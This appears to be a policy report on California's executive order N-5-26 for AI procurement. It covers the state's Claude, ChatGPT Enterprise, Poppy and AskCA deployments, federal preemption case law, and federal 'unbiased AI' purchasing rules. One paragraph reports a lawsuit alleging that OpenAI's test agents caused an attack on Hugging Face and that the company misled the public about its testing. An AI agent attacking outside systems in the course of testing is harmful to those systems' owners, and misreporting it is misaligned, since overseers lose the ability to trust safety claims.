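Newsom said that AI should not replace "the human work of government". Government Technology had earlier reported that labor leaders representing public employees were demanding that AI support workers and not displace them. But Newsom's announcement doesn't mention a job guarantee, and a department that halves the time a task takes will eventually have to decide what to do with the saved time. It is unclear whether unions, privacy groups or rival suppliers have objected to the agreement.

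StateScoop's *California agencies get access to Anthropic's AI tools at half price* reports that agencies remain responsible for accuracy, transparency and privacy when they use Claude. Maryland had made a similar agreement with Anthropic the year before, so "first-of-its-kind" overstates how new California's is.

### ChatGPT with no monthly fee

California's agreement with OpenAI followed on December 4, 2026. OpenAI offers state and local agencies ChatGPT Enterprise with no monthly fee per user and 50% off usage, according to its *Expanding AI access for California's public servants*. Agencies have no minimum license purchase or spending requirement, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Strikes Statewide Deal to Give California's Public Servants Access to AI* (2026). They request a quote, then order on Form 20A. OpenAI has scheduled an online information session for December 10, so it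 is too early to know how many agencies will buy ChatGPT Enterprise.

California got the same terms OpenAI had offered in September to every state, local and tribal government in the country. Those terms waive a fee that is normally $15 per user per month. The state agreement mainly gives departments a contract they can order from without negotiating their own.

OpenAI's evidence for the benefits comes from other states. In Minnesota, linguists use ChatGPT to draft translations and then check them, and work that once took weeks now takes under 48 hours. That would be useful in California, where many people need government information in languages other than English. The linguists' checks make this reasonably safe, and a department that skipped them would be taking a much bigger risk. OpenAI doesn't report how many errors the linguists had to correct.

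The agreement may cover more than office work. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Signs Statewide Deal to Bring ChatGPT Enterprise to California's Public Servants* that agencies can use it to build OpenAI's models into their own services. If so, some purchases would go well beyond the low-risk uses PS-033 was written for, and departments would need to send CDT a risk assessment for them. Faisal also reports that neither side has disclosed the agreement's total value.

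California's attorney general had sued OpenAI less than three weeks earlier. As Constantin explains, the state alleges that OpenAI's test agents caused a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that the company misled the public about its testing. Voters elect the attorney general separately from the governor, so it isn't contradictory for the state to buy from a company it is suing. Part 3 would not have stopped the purchase, because no court has ruled on the claims. The allegation about testing is more of a problem for Part 1, because a certification is useful only if companies describe their safeguards honestly.

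### Poppy, the state's own assistant

Poppy is a website where state employees can choose among about ten AI models from different companies. The California Department of Technology (CDT) began testing it in September 2025 and opened it to all departments on July 1, 2026. In its announcement, *Poppy* (2026), the department credits the 2023 order, not N-5-26. More than 2,700 employees in over 70 departments took part in the pilot, though another CDT page, also titled *Poppy*, lists more than 2,800 employees in 67 departments.

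CDT chooses the models and handles purchasing and security reviews for departments. By default, Poppy answers from official state websites and searches the wider internet only when a user asks. It is also designed to detect personal information automatically. During the pilot, the California Department of Technology's *Poppy Terms of Use* (2025) banned users from entering personal, health, tax or criminal justice data. That was a sensible precaution, but it kept much of departments' work with the public out of the pilot.

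In its announcement, CDT says pilot users reported saving time on high-volume tasks, but it doesn't say how much. *CDT's AI Assistant, Poppy, Goes Mainstream*, in Government Technology, reports that the department asked the Legislature for $1 million to expand Poppy this year.

| | Poppy | Claude | ChatGPT Enterprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statewide since | July 1, 2026 | June 29, 2026 | December 4, 2026 |
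| Who can buy it | State departments | State and local agencies | State and local agencies |
| Price | $8 per user per month, or $7,500 to $50,000 per department per month | Half the normal price per user | No monthly fee, and half the normal price for usage |
| Models | About ten, from several companies | Anthropic's | OpenAI's |

*Poppy* (2026), a June notice from the California Department of Technology to departments, gives Poppy's prices. The cheapest option depends on how much people use the tools. At $8 per user, Poppy would cost a department with 200 employees $1,600 a month. ChatGPT would cost less if each employee's usage came to under $16 a month at normal prices, since the department would pay half of that and nothing for employees who never logged in.

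Costs for heavy users are harder to compare because Poppy's price includes only a set amount of processing, and departments pay extra beyond that. Still, a department could sign up for ChatGPT because it has no monthly fee and then get a larger usage bill than it expected.

In September, the California Department of Technology (CDT) began letting departments run their own version of Poppy and decide which models and features their staff can use. CDT's *Tech Alert* (2026) describes this as a response to feedback. A department that handles tax records, for example, could turn off features it considers risky, but it would also have to maintain its version itself.

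### AskCA

The public tool that Newsom asked for in Part 4 is called AskCA. *Government, made easier. Governor Newsom introduces AskCA, a new AI-powered tool* (California Governor's Office, 2026) presented it on September 9 as "delivering on" the March order, making it one of the few results the governor's office has explicitly linked to N-5-26. The announcement came six weeks after the deadline, but the order only asked agencies to develop a pilot, and they may have had a working prototype by July. The announcement traces the idea to the state's response to the January 2025 Los Angeles wildfires.

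People can type or speak a question to AskCA about what has happened to them and get an answer that covers state and local services. For example, someone who has lost a home in a fire might need help from several agencies and not know which ones. The tool also covers finding a job, starting a business and family services.

The Office of Data and Innovation (ODI) used Claude to help build the collection of information that AskCA answers from. State experts in each subject help improve the responses. The governor's office says this "ensures" that verified sources back the answers. ODI's *About AskCA* page more realistically warns users that the prototype "may not always get things right".

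Like commercial chatbots, AskCA uses a language model to write its answers, so the two are more alike than StateScoop suggests when it contrasts AskCA with chatbots that simply generate conversational answers. Using checked sources makes invented answers less likely, but the model can still misread a source. For example, an official page might correctly give fire survivors 60 days to apply for a grant, while AskCA tells them they have 90. Someone who relied on that answer could miss the deadline and lose the grant.

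Early testers of AskCA included more than 140 fire recovery leaders and survivors from Altadena, a community that burned in the 2025 fires. ODI also tested it with a dozen job seekers at a job fair and more than 100 general users. That is a reasonable number for finding confusing wording or obvious mistakes, but too few to measure how often AskCA gets less common questions wrong, especially outside disaster recovery.

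**How the state measures accuracy.** U.S. Digital Response, a group that lends technology volunteers to governments, designed the tests that check whether AskCA uses legitimate government sources and answers accurately. Stanford University's RegLab helps measure its performance. Both groups are partners in the project, so their work is not independent, and no independent test of AskCA's accuracy appears to have been published. People could judge its accuracy much better from published error rates for each life event than from the current assurances.

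CalMatters tested an earlier state chatbot, made by the fire agency Cal Fire, and found that it couldn't tell users about evacuation orders, gave inaccurate information about how much of a fire was contained, and didn't reliably list what to pack for an evacuation. In The Markup's *California's fire protection agency made an AI chatbot* (2025), which covered those tests, Daniel Ho of Stanford said that evaluation should be a standard part of launching such a system. Ho, one of the state's critics on this point, directs RegLab, which is helping to evaluate AskCA.

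Researchers are still working out how to test these tools well. A team led by UC Irvine (2026) has received funding to develop ways to evaluate city chatbots. Bill Maurer, the university's dean of social sciences, says cities currently look at basic operating figures and not at whether chatbots help residents understand their rights. If the state judged AskCA by the number of questions it answered, it could also miss whether the answers helped people.

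AskCA is open only to testers, who must be adults living in California. FOX 11's *California launches 'Ask CA' AI tool to help residents access government services* reported in September that the pilot would start in October. ODI's director, Jeffery Marino, described a future AskCA that would simplify logins and bring departments' services together, but for now it mostly explains what is available.

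The California Office of Data and Innovation's *Privacy policy* tells users not to enter personal information such as an address, an email or health details, so AskCA can't safely look up someone's unemployment claim. It would also be hard to use AskCA to determine whether someone qualifies for help, since that often depends on the details they should leave out.

CalHR, the state's human resources department, was to be the first department to use the technology in a live service. Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils AskCA, AI Assistant to Help Californians Navigate State Services* (2026) describes a feature planned for September 30 that would let people upload a résumé to the state's job website and see matching state jobs. The feature would not require an account or store personal information.

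A résumé usually includes a name, an email and often an address, so this feature would process the kind of information that AskCA's users are supposed to leave out. Promising not to store that information protects users, but less than never receiving it would. The state's choice of job matching for the first live service is also odd after it tested AskCA with only a dozen job seekers. Someone who never sees a suitable job in their results has no reason to suspect a mistake, whereas they could check an answer about a grant against the official page.

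### The missing toolkit

Newsom also told the agencies to publish a toolkit on data minimization. AskCA's sign-up process is a good example of where an agency could limit the personal data it keeps. Testers have to prove their age and residency. According to the California Office of Data and Innovation's *We could not verify your identity* page, they can use Login.gov (the federal government's sign-in service), share a digital driver's license, or enter their details directly.

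To run the pilot, the California Office of Data and Innovation (ODI) needs to know that each tester is at least 18 and lives in California. An agency that practiced data minimization would check each tester's documents, record a yes or no for each requirement and delete the rest. Those records would be almost worthless to a thief, unlike records that included names, dates of birth, home addresses and license numbers. ODI follows the same principle when it promises in its *Research participant rights* never to connect testers' personal details to their comments.

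The toolkit was supposed to contain best practices, templates, contract provisions and checklists for reviewing programs. In this example, a template could limit the sign-up form to the necessary questions. A contract provision could require an outside identity-checking company to delete its copies, and a checklist could remind staff to check whether they still need the records once the pilot ends.

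Baker Botts expects the toolkit to influence future state contracts and advises companies to prepare for stricter limits on collecting, keeping and using data. But the toolkit would affect a company only if a department put the suggested provisions into that company's contract.

There is no sign of a published toolkit so far. This gap is more serious than the missing recommendations under Parts 1 and 3, because the order requires the agencies to publish the toolkit. The agencies were also supposed to help selected departments that hold sensitive data put the toolkit into practice, and it is unclear whether they have begun.

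### Strategy, shared practice and training

No update to the State Digital Strategy seems to be public either. The California Department of Technology's *Newsroom* recently listed six announcements from July to November 2026, and none concerned the strategy or the toolkit. One, made three days after the order's deadline, announced the next phase of the state's cybersecurity plan, a separate document. The list is not a complete record, and another agency could have published the strategy update or the toolkit.

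It is also unclear what the State Technology Council and the AI Community of Practice have done about AI since March. Officials could easily meet without leaving a public record, and the order is worded so loosely that a single presentation might satisfy it. A published list of mistakes departments have made with AI would be more useful, particularly to small departments buying it for the first time.

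By June 2026 the state had developed over 20 AI courses for its workers, and Faisal reports that CDT has trained more than 3,600 state employees in GenAI since 2024. CDT's training includes a six-week course for technology staff on testing and running AI systems. Both figures include work from before Newsom signed the order, so they don't show how much training has expanded since then.

The free training in the Anthropic agreement fits Newsom's request for partnerships with industry. It should help employees who already have Claude, but a company has little reason to teach its customers when not to use its product, so departments would still need someone else to teach that.

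### Asking Californians about AI and jobs

When Governor Newsom signed the order, he also announced that the state would use Engaged California, its website for public discussion, to gather the public's views on AI and work. The order does not require this consultation and mentions the website only in its recitals. The state had already used the site to collect ideas from state employees and to discuss wildfire recovery in Los Angeles, a discussion that drew 2,500 comments over six months.

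The new discussion opened on May 7, when the California Governor's Office published *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (2026), and was still running in August. Government Technology's *In the Age of AI, a New Approach to Public Engagement* reports that the state is using AI to turn people's comments into policy recommendations. This makes it practical to read thousands of comments, but the software could play down unusual or angry ones. The state also uses Claude to help run the website, so people with complaints about AI companies are partly relying on one of those companies' products to pass on their complaints. Publishing the original comments beside the recommendations would let outsiders check how well the two match.

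On May 21 Newsom signed another order, N-6-26, on how AI might affect jobs. The consultation's results are supposed to inform the work under that order. According to *Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order to prepare workers and businesses* (California Governor's Office, 2026), he asked agencies to consider severance standards, support for people who lose their jobs and ways for workers to own part of their companies. Like N-5-26, the order mostly calls for studies and recommendations. Recommendations on changing the state law that requires employers to give notice of mass layoffs were due within 180 days, by November 17.

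Newsom also asked for a public dashboard on AI's effects in different industries. StateScoop reported in late June that the state had launched a website, probably that dashboard, to track job losses related to AI.

N-6-26 also calls for a single online platform for government services, which sounds much like AskCA. But Newsom wants this platform eventually to identify every social service for which a person may be eligible. To do that, the state would have to collect information about the person's income, family and health, including much of what it now tells AskCA's users not to share.

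## Can the federal government override California's AI buying rules?

Congress could override California's AI buying rules, but it hasn't, and President Trump can't do so by executive order. The Trump administration has recommended that Congress leave states' own purchases alone. California's main legal risk comes from older federal laws. If the state used a certification or a ban to punish companies for how they behave elsewhere, a court might treat it as regulation and strike it down for conflicting with one of those laws. There is little to override yet, because N-5-26 doesn't appear to have produced such a rule.

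### What Trump wants from the states

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, a plan to limit state regulation of AI. In the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he argued that American companies are in a race with foreign adversaries and that 50 sets of state rules make compliance harder, especially for start-ups. He also objected that some states regulate business beyond their borders or push companies to build "ideological bias" into their models.

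The argument about start-ups is the best of these. A small firm with customers in 20 states may have to pay a lawyer to read 20 laws, which a large company can afford more easily. State purchasing forms can also differ, but a firm that finds California's form too expensive can choose not to bid.

Trump's example of ideological bias was a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which he said might force models to produce false results. According to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push to Override State* (2026), the law requires businesses that use high-risk AI to take reasonable care to protect consumers from foreseeable discrimination. Trump's example is less convincing because a business could often comply by testing its system or having a person review its decisions.

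Trump told federal officials to act in several ways:

- The Attorney General was to set up an AI Litigation Task Force within 30 days, with the sole job of challenging state AI laws that conflict with his policy.
- The Secretary of Commerce had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws.
- States with laws on that list were to lose access to some federal broadband money, as far as federal law allowed. Agencies were also to consider attaching similar conditions to other grants.
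- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state laws.
- Two White House advisers were to draft a recommendation for Congress on a single national policy.

On March 20, 2026, ten days before Newsom signed N-5-26, the White House released its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Under it, states could not regulate AI development or penalize developers when someone else uses their models to break the law. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said that differing state rules threatened to stifle innovation and jeopardize America's lead, according to PBS's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations*.

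### Newsom's case against Washington

Newsom presented N-5-26 as an answer to Trump. In the press release, he accused the federal government of dismantling contracting standards and trying to make companies violate their users' privacy and civil rights. The second accusation was probably about the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. He also said that Trump and congressional Republicans had proved incapable of passing even the most basic AI protections.

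He answered the argument about innovation with figures on California's AI industry. Between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2025, Bay Area companies raised 51% of the US AI start-up funding on Carta, a platform companies use to track who owns their shares. California also had 15.7% of the country's AI job postings in 2024.

Those figures are good evidence that California's rules hadn't driven the industry away. They do little to show that the rules cost companies nothing, because companies also go to the Bay Area for its investors and engineers. The figures also predate some of the state's most demanding AI laws, including SB 53.

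Trump objected mainly to rules for companies that offer AI to the public or to other businesses, while N-5-26 concerns companies that want to sell to the state government. Newsom didn't mention Trump or preemption in the order itself, and he referred to the federal government only in Part 2, on supply-chain risk designations.

### An exemption for state purchasing

Both federal documents allow for the kind of order Newsom issued. In the December order, Trump told his advisers not to propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on "State government procurement and use of AI". The March recommendations also exempt requirements for "a state's own use of AI, whether through procurement or services" such as policing and public education. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, discusses this exemption under the heading of concessions to the states.

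Newsom was therefore challenging Trump politically while using a power that Trump's policy leaves to the states. His press release doesn't mention the exemption, although Trump had announced it more than three months earlier.

The Policing Project's *Unpacking the New Federal AI Policy* concludes from the two documents that state laws on police use of AI face "no preemption risk". That fairly describes what the administration asked Congress to do, but it is too reassuring overall, because Congress can ignore the recommendations. The exemption in the December order also applies only to the proposal for legislation, and Trump didn't repeat it in his instructions on lawsuits, grants or the FCC.

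The task force could therefore sue over a state purchasing rule without disobeying the order. Such a rule would be an odd target, since the administration has said that states should keep power over their own purchasing, and California has stricter laws that apply to companies whether or not they sell to the state.

The same gap affects grants. Suppose a federal agency offers California $20 million over three years on condition that the state stops enforcing any AI law that conflicts with Trump's policy. If the agency counted an AI certification as such a law, California would have to stop requiring it for three years or give up the money. This would not be preemption, because the state could refuse the grant and keep the certification.

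California and the administration could also disagree about what the exemption covers. Part 1 of N-5-26 could cover misuse by a company's other customers. If California refused to buy from a company because of such misuse, the administration could argue that the state was penalizing a developer for someone else's conduct, and California could reply that it was only choosing a supplier. They would probably disagree less about child sexual abuse material, because the White House wants states to keep enforcing their general laws against it, including when the images are AI-generated.

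### Why an executive order isn't enough

Under preemption, valid federal law displaces conflicting state law. The federal law can be a statute that Congress passed or a regulation that an agency issued under powers Congress gave it, but not a president's instructions to federal officials. LawAI, a legal research institute, writes that the December order "does not, and could not, preempt any state AI laws". The order could only start work that might lead to preemption later.

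The privacy group EPIC goes further. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), it has contested every federal move towards preemption since December 2025 and argues that agencies can't erase state AI laws either. That is too strong as a general rule, because agencies can preempt state law on subjects Congress has put them in charge of. EPIC has a better argument if it means that Congress never put the FCC in charge of AI models.

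The FCC's work could affect Part 1, because a certification in which companies explain their safeguards is a kind of disclosure. It is unclear whether the FCC has proposed a standard, or whether such a standard would cover what a state asks its own suppliers.

Courts can set aside a state law that gets in the way of what Congress was trying to achieve, even if Congress never said it was overriding state law. Lawyers call this implied preemption. California could therefore lose a case over its purchasing rules under a federal law that doesn't mention AI.

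### When is a state only a buyer?

When a state chooses a software supplier as any customer would, courts call it a market participant. It then has more freedom from some federal limits than it has as a regulator. But the Supreme Court has several times refused to treat a state's purchases as ordinary buying when the state used them to punish companies or change their behavior.

Wisconsin once refused to buy from any company that courts had found to have violated the National Labor Relations Act three times in five years. The ban lasted three years. The state barred Gould Inc. in 1982 because of four cases against its divisions, none of which were in Wisconsin and all of which Gould had since sold. The state also refused to buy other companies' products if they contained Gould components.

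The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the ban in *Wisconsin Department of Industry, Labor and Human Relations v. Gould Inc.* (1986). Congress had put a federal board in charge of enforcing the act, and Wisconsin was adding its own punishment. The state admitted that it wanted to deter violations. The Court called the ban "tantamount to regulation" and said Wisconsin's use of its spending power made no real difference.

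Massachusetts won a similar dispute in 1993 because it was trying to get a construction job done. A state authority had to clean up Boston Harbor, a project expected to cost $6.1 billion over ten years, and a court had made no allowance for delays from strikes. The authority required every contractor to accept an agreement in which the building unions promised not to strike for ten years and workers had to join a union within seven days.

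Nonunion contractors sued, but the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously allowed the requirement in *Building and Construction Trades Council v. Associated Builders and Contractors*. The justices reasoned that a private developer could have made the same demand and that Congress had specifically permitted such agreements in construction. They also noted that the authority had tailored the requirement to "one particular job".

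Massachusetts lost a later case over foreign policy. In 1996 it restricted state purchases from companies it listed as doing business in Burma. A listed company could usually win a contract only if the next-lowest bid was more than 10% higher. Three months later, Congress passed its own sanctions on Burma, which the president could tighten, ease or suspend. A trade association sued on behalf of its members, 34 of which were on the state's list.

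In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the federal sanctions preempted Massachusetts's law, for three reasons. The state law weakened the president's control over economic pressure on Burma, since he couldn't lift the state's restrictions in return for reforms. It penalized companies for business that Congress had chosen to allow. And it made it harder for the president to negotiate with other countries on behalf of the whole United States. The Court ruled this way even though Massachusetts shared Congress's goal and Congress had never expressly banned state sanctions.

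California lost the case that most resembles Part 1. A state law barred employers that received state grants, or more than $10,000 a year from state programs, from using the money to support or oppose union organizing. Employers had to certify that they would comply and had to keep records to prove it. Violators could owe three times the amount they misspent, and any taxpayer could sue.

In *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America v. Brown* (2008), seven U.S. Supreme Court justices held that federal labor law preempted these rules because Congress wanted employers to be free to argue about unions. They found it "beyond dispute" that California was regulating. The record-keeping and the risk of lawsuits could discourage employers from speaking about unions even when they used their own money.

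Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, argued in dissent that California was only refusing to pay for the speech, and that Congress had put the same restriction on three of its own programs. That is a reasonable defense of a spending rule, but it wouldn't help a state that excluded companies for what they did with their own money.

### What the cases mean for N-5-26

A court would first ask whether California was acting as a buyer. If it wasn't, the challenger would still have to identify a federal law that the rule conflicted with. States routinely regulate companies, so classifying a purchasing rule as regulation doesn't make it invalid. The table applies these two questions to four rules California might adopt.

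| Possible rule | Buyer or regulator? | Risk of preemption |
|---|---|---|
| A benefits chatbot must reach a set level of accuracy in Vietnamese | Buyer, because the rule concerns the product and the job | Low |
| Every bidder offering AI must explain how it tests that product for bias | Probably a buyer, although the rule covers many contracts | Low |
| Every bidder must certify that none of its models, for any customer, displays harmful bias | Probably a regulator | Fairly low now, but higher if Congress bars states from regulating AI development |
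| The state bars any company that a court has found to have broken a federal privacy law | Probably a regulator, as in Wisconsin | Depends on the federal law, but potentially high |

The second rule isn't tailored to one job, because DGS would put it in many invitations to bid, but that alone shouldn't decide the matter. The justices in *Brown* also considered whether a rule was a legitimate response to the state's procurement needs, and a state clearly needs to know whether the software it uses treats people fairly. California would have a weaker case if it asked the same company about products the state doesn't use.

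Part 3 is at greater risk of preemption than Part 1 because it resembles the Wisconsin law. That law also relied on court rulings, so Newsom's phrase "judicially determined" wouldn't protect California. Like Wisconsin's law, Part 3 could also cover violations unrelated to the product the state is buying.

Some federal laws leave states more room than the labor law did. Congress has generally let states add their own protections against job discrimination, for example, so a ban based on discrimination cases would be easier to defend. California would be safer still if it excluded companies for breaking the state's own privacy laws, since a state can normally choose the penalties for violating its laws.

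GovOps should also be careful about borrowing from Public Contract Code section 10296, the California law on contractors that defy court orders over labor relations. That law covers nearly the same subject as Wisconsin's and might itself be struck down if challenged.

A hearing before any ban would help California's defense because the state could then decide case by case, as a careful customer would. The justices objected to the "rigid and undiscriminating" way Wisconsin's law worked, since three violations led to a ban whatever the company was selling.

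Part 2 is a different case, because it helps departments keep buying from a company and doesn't penalize anyone.

Trump listed interference with interstate commerce as one possible ground for suing states. That argument would be weak against a real purchasing rule, because the market participant idea developed in interstate commerce cases and protects states best there. The federal task force would have a stronger argument if the rule conflicted with a federal statute or regulation.

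Being a buyer wouldn't protect California from every constitutional claim. The justices noted in *Gould* that federal law often stops states from making spending decisions that private buyers can make. If DGS rejected a company because officials disliked the political opinions its chatbot expressed, the company could sue under the First Amendment. Asking a company how its benefits chatbot avoids giving people the wrong deadline should carry much less legal risk.

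### Could Newsom's own words hurt California in court?

A company challenging a rule based on N-5-26 would probably quote the order's recital describing procurement as a way "to shape market behavior". That sounds like an interest in setting policy, and in *Brown* the justices described the protected kind of buyer as a "market participant with no interest in setting policy".

Courts have used a state's own account of its aims before. In *Gould*, the justices relied on Wisconsin's admission that it wanted to deter violations. In *Brown*, they quoted the preamble to California's law, which declared a policy of staying neutral on unions, and noted that the law exempted some activities that helped unions organize.

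Many outsiders read N-5-26 the same way. Bloomberg Government's *California AI Order's Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up* (2026) quotes the recital and presents procurement as Newsom's way around stalled regulation. Pillsbury says the order uses the state's buying power to influence how companies develop AI, though it contrasts this with sweeping new regulation. Akin Gump also quotes the words about market behavior. A court would give these descriptions little weight, but they show how easily a challenger could make the same argument.

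California could reasonably reply that another recital gives a buyer's reason, which is that the state must make sure the AI tools it uses protect privacy and civil liberties. A court would also care more about the certification than about the recitals, including which products it covered and what happened to companies that refused to sign.

The state could also argue that large private customers try to influence their suppliers too. When the Supreme Court considered that argument in the Boston Harbor case, it accepted that a private company might boycott a supplier over its labor policy, but said this was a kind of regulation that states sometimes can't attempt, even though private buyers can.

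The recital would therefore matter most in a close case. It probably wouldn't lead a court to strike down a requirement to test a chatbot before the state buys it, because the state's practical reason would be obvious. It could seriously weaken the state's defense of a certification about everything a company sells, since California would struggle to explain what that had to do with its own purchases. DGS and CDT could reduce the risk by publishing a practical reason for each question they ask bidders.

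### Bills in Congress

Congress considered two earlier attempts to preempt state AI laws but enacted neither, according to Ropes & Gray. One was linked to the tax and spending package known as the One Big Beautiful Bill. Ropes & Gray also argues that gridlock in Washington has left a gap for states to fill, and cites N-5-26 as an example. The order fills only a little of that gap, because it doesn't protect anyone from AI that the state isn't buying.

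In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a draft bill that would suspend state laws "related to AI development" for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

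A federal ban on state laws about AI development would probably not affect ordinary purchasing rules. Asking a bidder how well its chatbot works in Vietnamese, for example, does not regulate how anyone develops AI. Refusing to buy from companies that train their models in a certain way would come closer to regulating development. Much would depend on the ban's final wording, including whether "laws" covered contract terms and bid forms.

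By September, Senate negotiators were working on a stricter approach. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a draft that would make AI companies legally responsible for taking reasonable care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. California could gain stronger federal protections but have less power to write its own. The effect on purchasing would again depend on whether the senators included the exemption that the White House recommended.

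Neither proposal looked easy to pass. In *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, Bullis (2026) counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers. In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI but warned that legislation might take time. Later that month, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that Congress was unlikely to pass anything on AI before the November elections, except perhaps a fairly weak measure on electricity costs.

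The elections may have improved the chances of a federal law. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) argues that they could lead to a national standard, although states would still have differing rules. A new Congress might be less inclined than Trump to override those rules, but a national standard could still displace some of them.

AI companies also signed voluntary commitments with Trump on September 29, 2026, in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new name for AI). The accord can't preempt California's rules because voluntary promises by companies aren't federal law. Congress could later turn some of these promises into a statute, and courts would then have to compare that statute with California's rules.

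### Lawsuits

Companies and individuals had already challenged California's AI laws without help from the White House. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a state law that required large online platforms to block deceptive AI-made election content. He found that Section 230 preempted it. That 1996 federal law doesn't mention AI, but it protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

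In December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued over California's requirement that developers publish information about their training data. It argued that the law would expose trade secrets and force it to speak. Both cases concern rules for companies in general, so California couldn't defend those laws by saying it was only a customer. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI* treats the court fight over Colorado's law as the test case in the dispute between Washington and the states.

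It is unclear whether anyone has sued over N-5-26 itself, or whether the federal task force has considered doing so. A suit against the order as it stands would probably fail early, because a company has to show that a rule has harmed it or soon will. Parts 1 and 3 asked officials for recommendations, and no company appears to have lost a contract because of them.

That would change if California adopted a mandatory certification. Gould sued after Wisconsin stopped buying from it, and trade associations brought the Burma and union speech cases on behalf of members that did business with the states involved. An association of technology companies could likewise sue on behalf of a member that lost a bid after refusing to certify.

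## Can one company satisfy both California and the federal government as buyers?

A company can probably sell AI to both governments under one set of policies for now. California hasn't adopted a certification, and the main federal purchasing agency softened its AI contract terms before they took effect. But the two governments mean different things by "bias", so a change made for one could displease the other. A company could often solve this by giving each government different settings. It would be unable to satisfy both only if one government dictated how the product worked for all its customers.

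### What federal buyers ask for

President Trump set the federal policy on July 23, 2025, in Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). Agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles. The models must be truth-seeking, which means they answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize accuracy and indicate uncertainty. They must also be ideologically neutral, which means they don't slant their answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgments unless users ask for them or can readily see them.

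One of Trump's examples was a model that changed the race or sex of the Founding Fathers in pictures. That is a fair complaint about accuracy. But his definition of DEI is hard to apply, because it includes both discrimination by race or sex and concepts that people use to explain discrimination, such as unconscious bias.

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) turned the principles into purchasing instructions that December. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies to request four things from anyone selling a language model:

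- a policy on acceptable uses
- a summary of the model's training, risks and test scores, often called a model card
- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles

Agencies may also ask the company for the results of its own bias tests and ask about any changes it made to comply with another government's regulations. The Department of Energy (2026) passed the guidance on to its own buyers in May. The guidance isn't binding on purchases for national security systems, and it expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

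The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs many of the contracts that federal agencies buy through, spent much of 2026 writing a standard AI clause. It published the first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March and a second in June. In *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) found the second draft milder in most respects but stricter on neutrality. BSA, a software industry group, objected in its comments that companies could not feasibly carry out the neutrality principles. It also said GSA had overlooked contractors' inability to impose requirements on the developers of the models they use.

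GSA then relaxed the wording again. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, describes the final clause.

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | AI supplied or used under a GSA contract | Language models that process government data, with exceptions | Language models that the government buys and that handle its data |
| Effort required | "Commercial efforts" to ensure truthful, neutral answers | Must ensure truthful, neutral answers | "Reasonable efforts" to make answers factual and objective |
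| Ideology | No favoring "ideological dogmas" such as DEI | The same, without naming DEI | Most of this wording is gone, but the government may test for "unsolicited ideological content" |
| Suspension | Until the company fixes the problem | Until the company fixes the problem | At any time |
| Company's share of the cost of removing a system after termination | Reasonable costs, with no cap | Capped at a percentage set for each contract | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

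The final clause took effect on October 19, as Robles (2026) reported in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*. GSA issued it as a "class deviation", a policy it can use before finishing formal rulemaking. Some people who had commented on the drafts were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice, according to Will's *‘Hallelujah’* (2026).

Companies could still face neutrality requirements. Trump's order tells agencies to require both principles in every contract for a language model, so an agency could add its own neutrality terms to GSA's clause.

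### How the two sets of demands compare

The table compares the three subjects in Part 1 of N-5-26 with the closest federal demands.

| Part 1 subject | Closest federal demand | Can a company meet both? |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal content | Agencies may ask what a company's filters block | Yes, usually with one policy |
| Harmful bias | Factual answers, no built-in ideology, and bias test results on request | Yes for governance, but some changes to the product may need separate settings |
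| Civil rights and civil liberties | Truthful and politically neutral answers | Mostly, but surveillance depends on who controls how the customer uses the product |

Satisfying both governments is easiest on illegal content, because neither wants a model that produces child sexual abuse material. A company might still need separate settings for a few customers. For example, federal investigators might want a model to summarize a suspect's messages, which a public chatbot would refuse to read.

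The two governments also agree on much of the third subject. For example, a chatbot that gives voters the correct polling date is truthful and protects voting rights.

Some products are subject to only one buyer's requirements. The federal rules mainly cover language models, and agencies decide whether to apply OMB's guidance to other AI. Part 1 of California's order is broader, so a conventional fraud-scoring system could need a California certification without having to meet the federal neutrality principle.

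A company that changes a model for California may have to tell its federal customers. GSA's June draft required contractors to disclose, within 30 days of winning a contract, whether they had configured a model to comply with non-federal laws or policies. The disclosure could have led a federal buyer to examine the product more closely, though the draft did not ban such models. OMB's version is optional, and because it mentions only regulations, it might not cover a promise in a California contract.

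### A hiring tool that rejects qualified women

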